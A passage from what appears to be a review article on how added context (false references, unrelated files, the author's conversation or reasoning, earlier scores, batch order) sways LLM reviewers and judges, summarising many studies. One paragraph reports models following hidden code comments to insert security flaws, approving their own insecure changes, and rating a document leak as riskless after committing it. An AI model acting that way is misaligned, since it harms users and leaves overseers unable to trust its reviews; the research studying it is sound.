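| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

With false references, three of these models scored no better on SciQ than the 50% they would have got by rejecting every candidate. Their typical mistake was to reject a candidate that plainly matched the reference in the prompt. Size alone did not help, and in some model families the larger version did worse.

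The models appear to have relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference. When Lee and colleagues chose false references that matched errors in a model's own knowledge, the loss almost disappeared, so the models could make the comparison. Losses were larger when the false reference was a famous person, and smaller for questions about fast-changing facts, where what a model learned in training is less reliable.

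Changes to the prompt helped only partly. For GPT-4o on SciQ with random false references, firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although the same request reduced the loss when the false references were plausible. The version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason followed the reference far more closely than the plain version, so reasoning is not harmful in itself.

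Whether a reviewer is wrong to rely on its own knowledge over the reference depends on why the two disagree. If the model's knowledge is out of date, or the reference describes a private policy or a fictional setting, such a reviewer will reject good work. But if the reference is mistaken, the reviewer's own knowledge protects the verdict from that mistake.

By the same logic, GPT-5's high scores are not entirely reassuring. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as correct when it agreed with the reference, even if the reference was false. With false references on SciQ, GPT-5 scored 95.3% by this standard. Half of the verdicts concerned true answers and half concerned false ones, so GPT-5 must have rejected at least 90% of the true answers and accepted at least 90% of the false ones. It was following its instructions, but a reviewer that follows references this closely turns almost every mistake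 in an answer key into a wrong verdict, whereas GPT-4o would have overruled many of them. Checking the references therefore becomes more important as reviewers get better at following them.

### The reviewer's own answer as a reference

A reviewer may also compare the work with an answer of its own, even when the prompt contains no reference. Kumar and colleagues found a possible case of this on HaluEval's factual questions. They had predicted that an output-only reviewer would do worse if they removed the question from its prompt, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The share of correct answers it flagged fell from 54% to 20%, while the share of made-up answers it caught fell from about 83% to 78%.

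Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the model to form a belief about the answer and then flag answers that differed from it. The results with false references make this plausible by showing how strongly a model's own knowledge can influence its verdicts. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

Withholding questions from reviewers because of this result would be a mistake. A reviewer that sees neither the question nor the supporting text can hardly check a short factual answer, so a score of 0.790 suggests that the made-up answers in HaluEval differ in style from the correct ones. On RAGTruth, the collection of answers written from retrieved passages, adding the question had almost no effect on the output-only reviewer. Reviewers also need the question to tell whether an answer addresses it.

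Some designs explicitly compare the work with the reviewer's own answer. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge model first answers the question and then uses its answer as the reference. This made it much better at recognising incorrect answers when its own answer was right, but it tended to penalise correct work when its own answer was wrong. Such references therefore help most where the reviewer could have done the task itself, and add little independent information where it could not. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, self-written references raised average accuracy by only one percentage point, from 72.3% to 73.3%.

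Having the reviewer restate the source in its own words does not seem to help either. Kumar and colleagues had the model do this with long documents before it judged summaries of them, with the original text still in the prompt. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. In a control, the model restated the rubric instead and did no better, so the extra writing may have caused the loss rather than the content of the restatements.

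### Documents about something else

Automated systems sometimes attach the wrong file to a review or retrieve passages unrelated to the work. Kumar and colleagues simulated this on RAGTruth by replacing each item's true passages with those from another item of the same task and similar length.

| Passages shown to the reviewer | Share of errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
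| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's passages | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true passages | 92% | 7.5 |

With the wrong passages, the reviewer made 69% more false complaints than with none (20.9 versus 12.4). The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the higher figure comes from 50 error-free answers and the lower one from 100. The reviewer also found more of the real errors, even though Kumar and colleagues state in their design rules that wrong material does not help a reviewer find more. They attribute this to the reviewer flagging more text overall, so that some of the extra complaints happened to be about real errors. A reviewer would be expected to flag more text if it checked each claim against the passages and found no support for it.

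A team that measures only how many errors its reviewer catches would therefore mistake the effect of a misfiled document for an improvement. The number of complaints about work known to be sound is a better warning sign. Irrelevant material also harms models that write answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45% of HaluEval's questions correctly with no supporting text, but 20% when it was given the text for a different question. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 32% to 20%.

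Irrelevant documents did much less damage when the reviewer also had the true source. When Kumar and colleagues placed the true passages among two, five or ten unrelated documents, the share of errors found fell from 92% to 90%, 89% and 87%, respectively. Even with ten, about 85% of the source's benefit remained, though they had predicted that at least half would be lost. If a developer is unsure which of several files the reviewer needs, including a few too many is safer than leaving out the right one.

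This experiment tested only unrelated documents, so its result should not be extended to documents that are nearly right. An outdated version of a policy, for example, covers the same points as the current version but contradicts it on some of them. A reviewer given both could reject work for breaking a rule that no longer applies. Unrelated documents are less likely to cause that kind of mistake.

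### Reviewers that know the true label

Sometimes the extra material is the correct classification of the item. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine image-reading models to describe short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other; in others it chases or follows the other; in the rest both drift at random. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B then scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the clip.

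Like the human raters in the original psychology studies, these reviewers knew the type and script of the clip each description was about. An early version of the prompt also included the expected score, based on human averages. For clips with persuasion or deceit, the expected intention score was 4 to 5. In an audit, the same reviewers scored the same descriptions again without the expected score. The mean intention score for these clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31, and from 2.33 to 2.25 in a variant of the task with unnumbered frames. The median scores did not change.

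The expected score thus acted as an anchor, pulling the ratings up slightly. Zhang and colleagues point out that this worked against their main finding, that the models attributed less intention to the triangles than typical adults do. But the reviewers knew the type of clip in both versions, so the audit does not measure how much that knowledge affected their scores.

Giving the reviewer the clip's label and script could bias the intention score. The reviewer needs the script to judge whether a description fits the clip, but the intention score concerns only the description. "The large triangle coaxes the small one" attributes the same amount of intention whether or not the triangles were drifting at random, but a reviewer told that they were may give it a lower score. A cleaner design would collect the intention score first, without the label or script, and then score the fit in a separate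 model call that includes both.

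## The author's instructions and working history: the small-scale experiments

A reviewer may also receive the prompt that requested the work, the conversation in which the author drafted it, or the author's reasoning. The reviewer needs the requirements this material contains. The rest may help it understand the work, but may also lead it to accept choices it should question.

UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents* recommend giving a reviewing agent the changed lines of code without the builder's conversation, whose history "includes every compromise it made". The slides include no measurements of whether this improves reviews. Most experiments that have tried to measure the effect are small, and the researcher who ran the most direct one has withdrawn some of its claims.

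### The Cross-Context Review experiment

In March 2026 a researcher named Song published an experiment called Cross-Context Review, and later revised it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 works in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model planted five errors in each work, 150 in total. One of them made a business-day calculator count Saturdays. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions:

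1. Full history: the model reviewed the work in the conversation that had produced it.
2. Full history, reviewed twice: after a first review in that conversation, the model had to check the work again.
3. Prompt plus work: a fresh session contained the original request and the work.
4. Work alone: a fresh session contained only the work.

Song ran each condition three times on every work, for 360 reviews. A program compared the complaints with the list of planted errors. Precision is the share of complaints that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that some complaint matches. F1 combines the two:

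F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer makes four complaints about a work with five planted errors, and two of the complaints match planted errors. Precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. A reviewer cannot get a high F1 by complaining about everything, because its precision would be low, or by reporting only the one error it is sure of, because its recall would be low.

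The figures below come from Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, an October study that audited and reanalysed the records.

| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| Prompt plus work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
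| Full history, reviewed twice | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

The work-alone condition scored 4.8 points higher than the prompt-plus-work condition, with a p-value of 0.057. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The 0.057 appears to include a correction for three comparisons. The October study corrected for nine and got 0.228. The gap was +13.4 points in the first run, +4.2 in the second and −3.2 in the third, and this inconsistency is a stronger reason for doubt than either p-value.

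Only the advantage over the repeated same-session review held up, with a p-value of 0.004 in the revision and 0.011 in the October study. That advantage came mostly from the first run, where the gap between work alone and the repeated review was 18.5 points, compared with 2.5 in the second run and −0.2 in the third. The repeated review also had a disadvantage that had little to do with history. Its prompt suggested that the model might have missed something and asked it to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. Its recall was lower than that of a single review in the same conversation, which suggests that Song scored only the second list of complaints. If so, the model lost credit for any error it had already reported and did not repeat.

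Reviewers with the full history scored 3.3 points higher than those with the prompt alone, even though the full history includes the prompt. The ranking therefore also fits poorly with the idea that a reviewer gets worse the more it knows about how the work was made.

### What the revision withdrew

The first version reported that work alone was significantly better than all three alternatives, but its tests used only the first run. The revision averages the runs and withdraws the claims that work alone was significantly better than the single same-session review and prompt plus work.

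The audit also led Song to exclude the third run of the full-history condition. In that run, 92% of the complaints appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody can confirm that a model produced them in a review. Full history averages about 24.5% with that run included, roughly four points below work alone, but excluding it narrows the gap to 1.5 points (p = 0.26).

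The remaining records for the four conditions are almost as hard to check. The software that ran the reviews transcribed the results into files without keeping the model's raw output, and in several runs all 30 files carry the same timestamp. The exact prompts for these sessions are also missing. Song describes the records as unverified.

Another problem is that some reviews were in English, although the works and the list of planted errors were in Korean. According to the revision, the fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. The October study instead reports that in the first run 20 of the 30 work-alone reviews were in English, while the reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the work-alone condition. But the matching program looked for keywords from the Korean error list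 and may have missed correct complaints in English, which would disadvantage that condition. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown.

The scoring was rough. A complaint about the right line counted as a match even if it described a different problem, and a correct complaint about an error that nobody had planted counted as a false positive. Song did not check the matches by hand.

The design also made the history unlikely to do harm. Because the model planted the errors in separate sessions, the conversation that produced a work contained no decision that led to them. When an author makes a real mistake, the conversation may include a plausible argument for it, and this experiment could not measure whether reading that argument makes a reviewer more likely to accept the mistake.

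### Repeated rounds

In a follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second round of review helps when each round takes place in its own session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 works. In the fullest version, the reviewer also wrote questions, a separate session answered them in the author's place, and a new session reviewed the work with the questions and answers in its prompt. Of the two other versions, one gave the second reviewing session only the questions, and the other gave it only the work.

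| Review process | False positives per work | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review of the work alone | 5.2 | 53% | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions | 9.2 | 59% | 29.3% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 8.5 | 61% | 30.3% |
| Second review with the work alone | 9.7 | 62% | 26.3% |

On average, the second round with questions and answers found 0.37 new planted errors per work and added 3.24 false positives. According to Song, the first round finds the easy errors, and the model then makes up weaker complaints because it is prompted for more.

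The discussion also distracted the reviewer. In a pilot where it also had to check the author's answers, three of its four new complaints in one case were about those answers instead of the work. Song called this review target drift. With a new prompt to treat the answers as reference only and look for errors in the work, the reviewer's false positives fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per work.

These results are better evidence against a second round of review than against background material. Among the second-round versions, the one with the most background had the highest F1, and the one in which the second session saw only the work had the lowest. The work-only version scored lowest partly because a fresh session finds many of the same errors again, and each duplicate reduced precision. With duplicates removed, the single review still averages about 4 points more than the version with the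 most background, down from 7, and about 6 points more than the work-only version, down from 11.

Song recommends spending extra computation on parallel reviews. When Song kept only complaints that appeared in at least two of three independent reviews, the F1 was 39.3%, slightly above the 37.6% for one review. These scores are not comparable with those of the first experiment, because Song had changed the matching program. The paper still cites the first version's withdrawn results as established.

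In a smaller pilot for *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 confirm or reject 15 complaints from an earlier review of three of the works, and it confirmed all of them. The F1 of the complaints was 32.9%, so probably only about five matched planted errors, though some of the others may have been real flaws. Song attributed the result to deference. But no reviewer judged the same complaints without seeing the first reviewer's reasoning, so the result could also reflect a general tendency to approve complaints.

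### A different model as reviewer

In the October study, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed the same works, each with and without the original request and always in a session separate from the author's. The study is therefore another test of whether the request helps, and its records are better because the raw output survives.

| Reviewer | F1, prompt plus work | F1, work alone | Recall, prompt plus work | Recall, work alone |
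|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first experiment) | 23.8% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% |

All four models found slightly more of the planted errors when they did not see the request. Song suggests that a reviewer with the request checks the work against it and overlooks other faults. But Song did not test the differences for significance, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks from 3.0 to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

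The request's average effect on GPT-5.4 was near zero, but the effect varied widely between types of work. F1 was higher with the request than without it on programs (37.2% against 29.8%) and lower on presentation scripts (15.4% against 25.8%). With only ten works of each type, these differences could be chance, but it would make sense for the request to help most with programs, where it sets out what the code has to do.

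No reviewer from another company scored significantly higher than Opus given only the work, but a different model did find different errors. With only the work to review, Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors in one review each, whereas Opus found 64 in two reviews. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining models.

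The same data suggest that removing the history did little to change which errors Opus found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two work-alone reviews by Opus overlapped by 52% on average, while a work-alone review and a full-history review overlapped by 60%. If the history had kept Opus from noticing particular errors, the second figure would probably have been lower.

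### Stronger evidence about reviewing in the same conversation

A larger set of experiments did find that the conversation affects a model's ratings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Each model rated an action, such as a code change or a forwarded email, either in a new context or as a follow-up in the conversation where the action had just taken place. The action was identical in both conditions.

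In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and rated them, and the projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its fixes in a new context, 0.92 when it rated them one turn after writing them, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in the same response. AUROC fell mainly because the model gave faulty fixes higher ratings.

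Some of the shifts were dangerous. Khullar and colleagues used hidden code comments to instruct the model to introduce security flaws, and kept the cases where it complied. In one such setting, the model was five times as likely to approve its insecure change when it reviewed the change in the conversation where it had made it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

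This seems to conflict with Song's experiment, where a single same-session review was only 1.5 points behind a review of the work alone. The placement of the work may be one reason. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the action was part of the model's own earlier output, while Song's script pasted the work into a new message from the user, even in the full-history condition. That may have made the model treat it more like someone else's work, though the missing records make this hard to confirm. Song also asked for a list of errors rather than a rating, and 60 full-history reviews with noisy scoring could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect.

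Another pilot found no harm from keeping the conversation history when a model judged a correction to its own draft. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as to write in capital letters, and prepared one correction for each that a program had confirmed to be valid. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the correction in the same conversation, while a different model did so in a fresh session with the task, the draft and the correction.

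Over 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections and outsiders 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so authors were at least not much more likely than outsiders to reject a valid correction. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and the outsider always came from a different family than the author, so the two groups differed in more than their background. Outsiders' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on which model's drafts they judged, while authors' rates stayed near 15%. The pilot also tested whether a model accepts a specific correction, which is easier than finding an error unprompted.

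### Why the history might matter

One explanation is anchoring on the earlier answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models given wrong answers earlier in a conversation often repeated those mistakes, and became more confident after seeing an answer whether or not it was right. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model given a short note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers when its earlier reasoning was absent, but only 23.3% when that reasoning appeared as its previous turn. Adding an argument to the note raised the lower rate to 71.4%. This suggests that a reviewer can still correct itself when its earlier reasoning is present, but may need more than a note saying it is wrong.

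Another explanation is that models favour their own output. The results of Khullar and colleagues partly support this, because in the coding experiments the bias was much weaker or absent when a model saw another model's code in the same position. Merely stating in a new context that the reviewer had written the code had little effect. *Position Matters More Than Channel* suggests otherwise, because replaying a correct answer protected it against bad advice, and most of that protection remained when the text was not the model's own. The two studies used different tasks, so both explanations may hold. A model may stick to whatever appears in its previous turn, and more so if it wrote the text.

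Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated a model's knowledge of an error from its willingness to correct it. Tsui inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished response, then let the model continue. The self-correction blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the user makes the error, but only 20% of the time when the error is in its own response, has a blind spot of 67%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The models had not made the errors in the main test themselves, so this too is evidence that the effect depends on where an error appears rather than who wrote it.

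The blind spot is a weaker argument for fresh sessions than its size suggests. Models trained to reason showed little or none of it, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% in the others. Those models also had to notice the error without being asked to check anything, whereas a reviewer is explicitly told to look for errors. When mistakes that the models had made naturally and left uncorrected were moved to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to correct. The models may have been unable to correct most of the remaining mistakes in any session.

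A third explanation is that models use information less well as their input gets longer. This probably matters in work sessions with hours of tool output, but it explains little of the evidence above. Khullar and colleagues found bias after a single earlier turn. Song's reviewers that saw the prompt and the work scored lower than those that saw the full history, even though their inputs were much shorter. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, adding ten unrelated documents reduced the share of errors found by only five percentage points.

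A fresh session removes the earlier turns and shortens the input, but the same model still reads the text, so any preference for the style or assumptions of its own writing remains. Only a different reviewer could address that, and it would have its own gaps in knowledge. In Song's October study, about 9% of the false positives from the other companies' models came from what those models had or had not learned in training. Most of these claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

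### Showing the author's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and a developer can pass this text to a reviewer in a fresh session. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning text. Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly, so a good reviewer would have rejected most of its answers.

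| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

(These percentages convert the published figures, which are shares of all 500 answers, into shares of the wrong or correct ones.)

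The reasoning persuaded the weaker reviewer to accept nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead found faults in it, and its verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time, up from 75.8%. Tu and colleagues count this as a benefit, but a reviewer could improve its score just by rejecting more answers, because most of them were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose slightly, from 73% to 76%.

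The quality of the writing mattered as well as its truth. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, nearly all the reviewers became more likely to reject the answer. Reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 made every reviewer more likely to accept wrong answers. Persuasive authors can therefore mislead even strong reviewers, and the risk may grow as authors improve.

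### The case for showing the author's intent

Song's experiments could not show the main benefit of giving the reviewer the user's request, because none of the planted errors was defined as a departure from it. The five types of error were wrong facts, contradictions, problems in the intended setting, passages that readers could misunderstand, and missing content. A reviewer could find many of these from the work itself or from general knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues found that extra source material tends to reduce the number of such errors caught. In their revision experiment, however, hiding the requirements from the reviewer did clear harm.

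Knowing the intent behind code also helps a reviewer interpret a discrepancy. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) studied people who reviewed code alongside the prompt that had generated it. Of the 14 who reported using the prompt, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, and seven as documentation that helped them understand the code. Some of those who checked the code against the prompt wondered whether a mismatch was a mistake in the code or an unclear request, which a reviewer that sees only the code cannot ask.

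Reading the prompt as documentation is riskier because the reviewer learns what the code is meant to do before checking what it does. In the study, participants who did this typically read the prompt before the code. A language model might also read an author's explanation first and overlook a step that the explanation describes but the code omits.

The evidence is therefore stronger for withholding the author's conversation and reasoning than for withholding the request. Khullar and colleagues found a substantial bias when the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and Tu and colleagues found that reasoning can mislead even strong reviewers. In Song's experiments, seeing the request made reviewers only slightly and inconsistently worse at finding errors, most of which did not depend on the request. Reviewers also received each request whole, so the experiments don't isolate the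 effect of its requirements.

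## Earlier scores and verdicts in the reviewer's context

Review systems usually store their past judgements, and some of these end up in later prompts. When an author resubmits a draft, the prompt may include the previous version's score. When a model reviews several items in one conversation, all its earlier verdicts remain in the context. Some systems also look up similar past cases, or add a scored example to the prompt, to make reviews more consistent.

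### An earlier score for the same work

The three-prompt experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on earlier scores. One of its prompts included a random earlier score and other metadata about the revision. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. GPT-5.2 had been instructed to write competent but not exceptional texts for tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Each model scored each text 100 times per prompt at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 calls.

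The table compares the prompt that included the earlier score with the prompt that had no metadata.

| Reviewer | Change in mean score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
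| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The pass rates of the last two models may have changed by chance. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by less than a tenth of a point, but its pass rate fell by almost six percentage points, presumably because many of its scores were close to 4. Scores fell by only 0.05 on average for code review, but by about 0.3 for each of the other three types of task.

The many calls make the averages for these 20 texts precise but don't make the texts more representative. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's shift varied so much from text to text that its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25.

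The experiment does not establish that the score caused the drop. The prompt with the score also had a metadata block with an attempt number, while the prompt that only called the text a revision did not. "Attempt: 4" might make a reviewer suspicious whatever score follows it. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and note that separating the two effects would take a matching block with an irrelevant number. They also used only earlier scores below the pass mark, since accepted work would not come back for another review. The results therefore don't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one.

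Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the size of the earlier score matters by examining the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to each possible first digit of its score for one creative-writing text. Without metadata, the model put 93% on a 5 and 7% on a 4. With metadata, it put nearly all the probability on a 4, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The model seemed to respond to the presence of the metadata rather than the value of the earlier score. Of three Llama models, only the smallest showed this pattern, and only in part.

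But the first digit is a coarse measure, since every score from 4.0 to 4.9 begins with a 4. A second text, a summary, also gave a different result. GPT-4.1's new score for it rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score. The attempt number was always 2 in this test, so only the earlier score can explain the rise. The published slope and averages imply a new score of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with 4.25 without any metadata. For this summary, the value of the earlier score accounted for most of the shift, and a score just below the pass mark barely lowered the new one. With only one text supporting each conclusion, we can't rule out that the size of an anchor matters.

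### Wrong labels in real compliance data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier, Llama-3-8B, had classified about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then reviewed the samples with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

The classifier had mislabeled 222 samples. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it did not see the classifier's earlier label and 11.3% when it did. For the 219 samples the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers replaced the label with a random wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these samples fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without a label, a harmful flip rate of 10.18%. As with the numerical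 scores, the label came with other metadata, so these results measure the effect of the whole block.

These figures do not imply that showing earlier labels would lower accuracy in normal use, because every label GPT-4.1 saw in the experiment was wrong. The experiment therefore measured the harm from deferring to wrong labels but not the benefit that correct labels might bring. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 samples in the first group and 167 in the second, or 215 of 441 (49%), which is no better than the old classifier. A reviewer with that accuracy might do well to take the classifier's label into account.

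However, a company that pays for a second review mainly wants it to catch the first reviewer's mistakes. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's mistakes without the classifier's label in the prompt, but only 25 with it. Even when it had not seen the label, GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's exact mistake in 66% of the 222 cases, so the two models already shared many errors before the label added more. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried warning the model to ignore the metadata and asking it to reason step by step, with mixed results.

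### Good neighbours make an item look worse

Verdicts on other items can also affect a review, and not always in the direction anchoring would predict. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models grade the relevance of passages to a search query from 0 to 3. Each batch had two versions, one starting with four or eight passages that human assessors had graded 0, and the other with passages they had graded 3. Both versions then continued with the same four or eight passages, all with a human grade of 2.

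GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave later passages lower scores when the earlier ones were highly relevant than when they were irrelevant. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches, and did slightly the opposite in the longest. Chen and colleagues call the main pattern threshold priming, after a similar finding in human assessors. It is the reverse of anchoring, which would pull later scores towards earlier ones. Here, scores fell after highly relevant passages, as if those passages had raised the standard.

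Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* by telling models to imitate people with particular personalities. A highly agreeable persona reduced the effect in all eight test settings for two Llama 3 models but in none for GPT-3.5. The study did not check whether any persona made the grades more accurate, so it offers little reason to use one.

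### A history of verdicts in the same conversation

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested what happens when a model judges many items in one conversation. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes or no to whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They judged 63 test items both in a fresh session and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with correct answers. Those answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or an even mix. Each model judged each item ten times per condition, for about 84,000 calls.

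A history of earlier turns changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Five turns had about as much effect as fifty. Answers shifted about three times as much on items where the model had been inconsistent in a fresh session as on items where it had always given the same answer. The effect was therefore larger on close calls, where a second look is most useful.

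Mostly negative histories had the stronger effect, changing the probability of a given answer by an average of 16.9 percentage points, ignoring direction, compared with 11.1 points for mostly positive ones. The direction is less clear. Temkit writes that histories push models toward "no", but the paper's numbers imply the opposite. Its bias score for a mostly negative history is the probability of "no" with the history minus the probability without it, and the average is −0.11, which means fewer rejections.

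Other results in the paper agree with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering "Yes" about code rose from 0.13 after both positive and negative histories. In five content moderation examples, the same model rejected a comment all ten times in a fresh session and accepted it all ten times after a mostly negative history.

If the formula is right, every kind of history made the models more lenient. The probability of "yes" rose by about 11 points after mostly negative histories, 10 after balanced ones and 5 after mostly positive ones. The paper's headline average of five points would then be too low, because it subtracts the rise after positive histories instead of adding it. The correct average would be about nine points. The larger rise after negative histories would also fit threshold priming, which predicts more leniency after a run of bad items than after a run of good ones.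 Whether or not the formula is right, a company should not rely on the direction of the shift. The share of changed answers does not depend on the direction.

### Why position did not matter in one experiment

Temkit also tested whether recent verdicts have more influence than old ones. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 turns, five from a mostly negative history and 45 from a balanced one. The shift was 36 points when those five came first, 39 when they came last and 38 when they were scattered. Temkit concludes that five such turns are enough to bias the models wherever they appear.

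A simpler explanation is that the five negative turns added nothing measurable, so their position could hardly matter. In another part of the study, fifty balanced turns shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points on the same code, or about 38 on average. When Temkit replaced the earlier verdicts with fifty trivia questions, the shifts were only 5 and 18 points. Most of the effect thus came from having judged other items in the conversation, and little from whether those verdicts were favourable.

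Position did matter when models judged many items in a single prompt, which developers often do to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Assigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and short school answers. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points fewer. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On the easy task of assigning star ratings to reviews, the smaller models changed only 3% to 4%.

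Most of this instability came from the order of the other items and the position of the item itself. Reordering the rest of the batch changed 4% of decisions in the first position, where the model had not yet written any verdicts, and 10% to 12% in other positions. Xie and Alanwar also edited batches partway through. Swapping in verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. So hiding earlier verdicts would not be enough if the earlier items stayed in the prompt.

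Overall accuracy barely changed in these experiments, because the shifts went in both directions. Xie and Alanwar explain how small disturbances can change so many decisions by treating each verdict as a hidden score that passes if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose half of all items pass, and the hidden scores of the same items in two different batches have a correlation of 1 − D. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of decisions that differ is

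arccos(1 − D) / π

If D is 0.01, the scores are almost identical, but 4.5% of decisions still differ. If D is 0.10, 14.4% differ. A team that checks only the correlation between scores could easily miss these differences.

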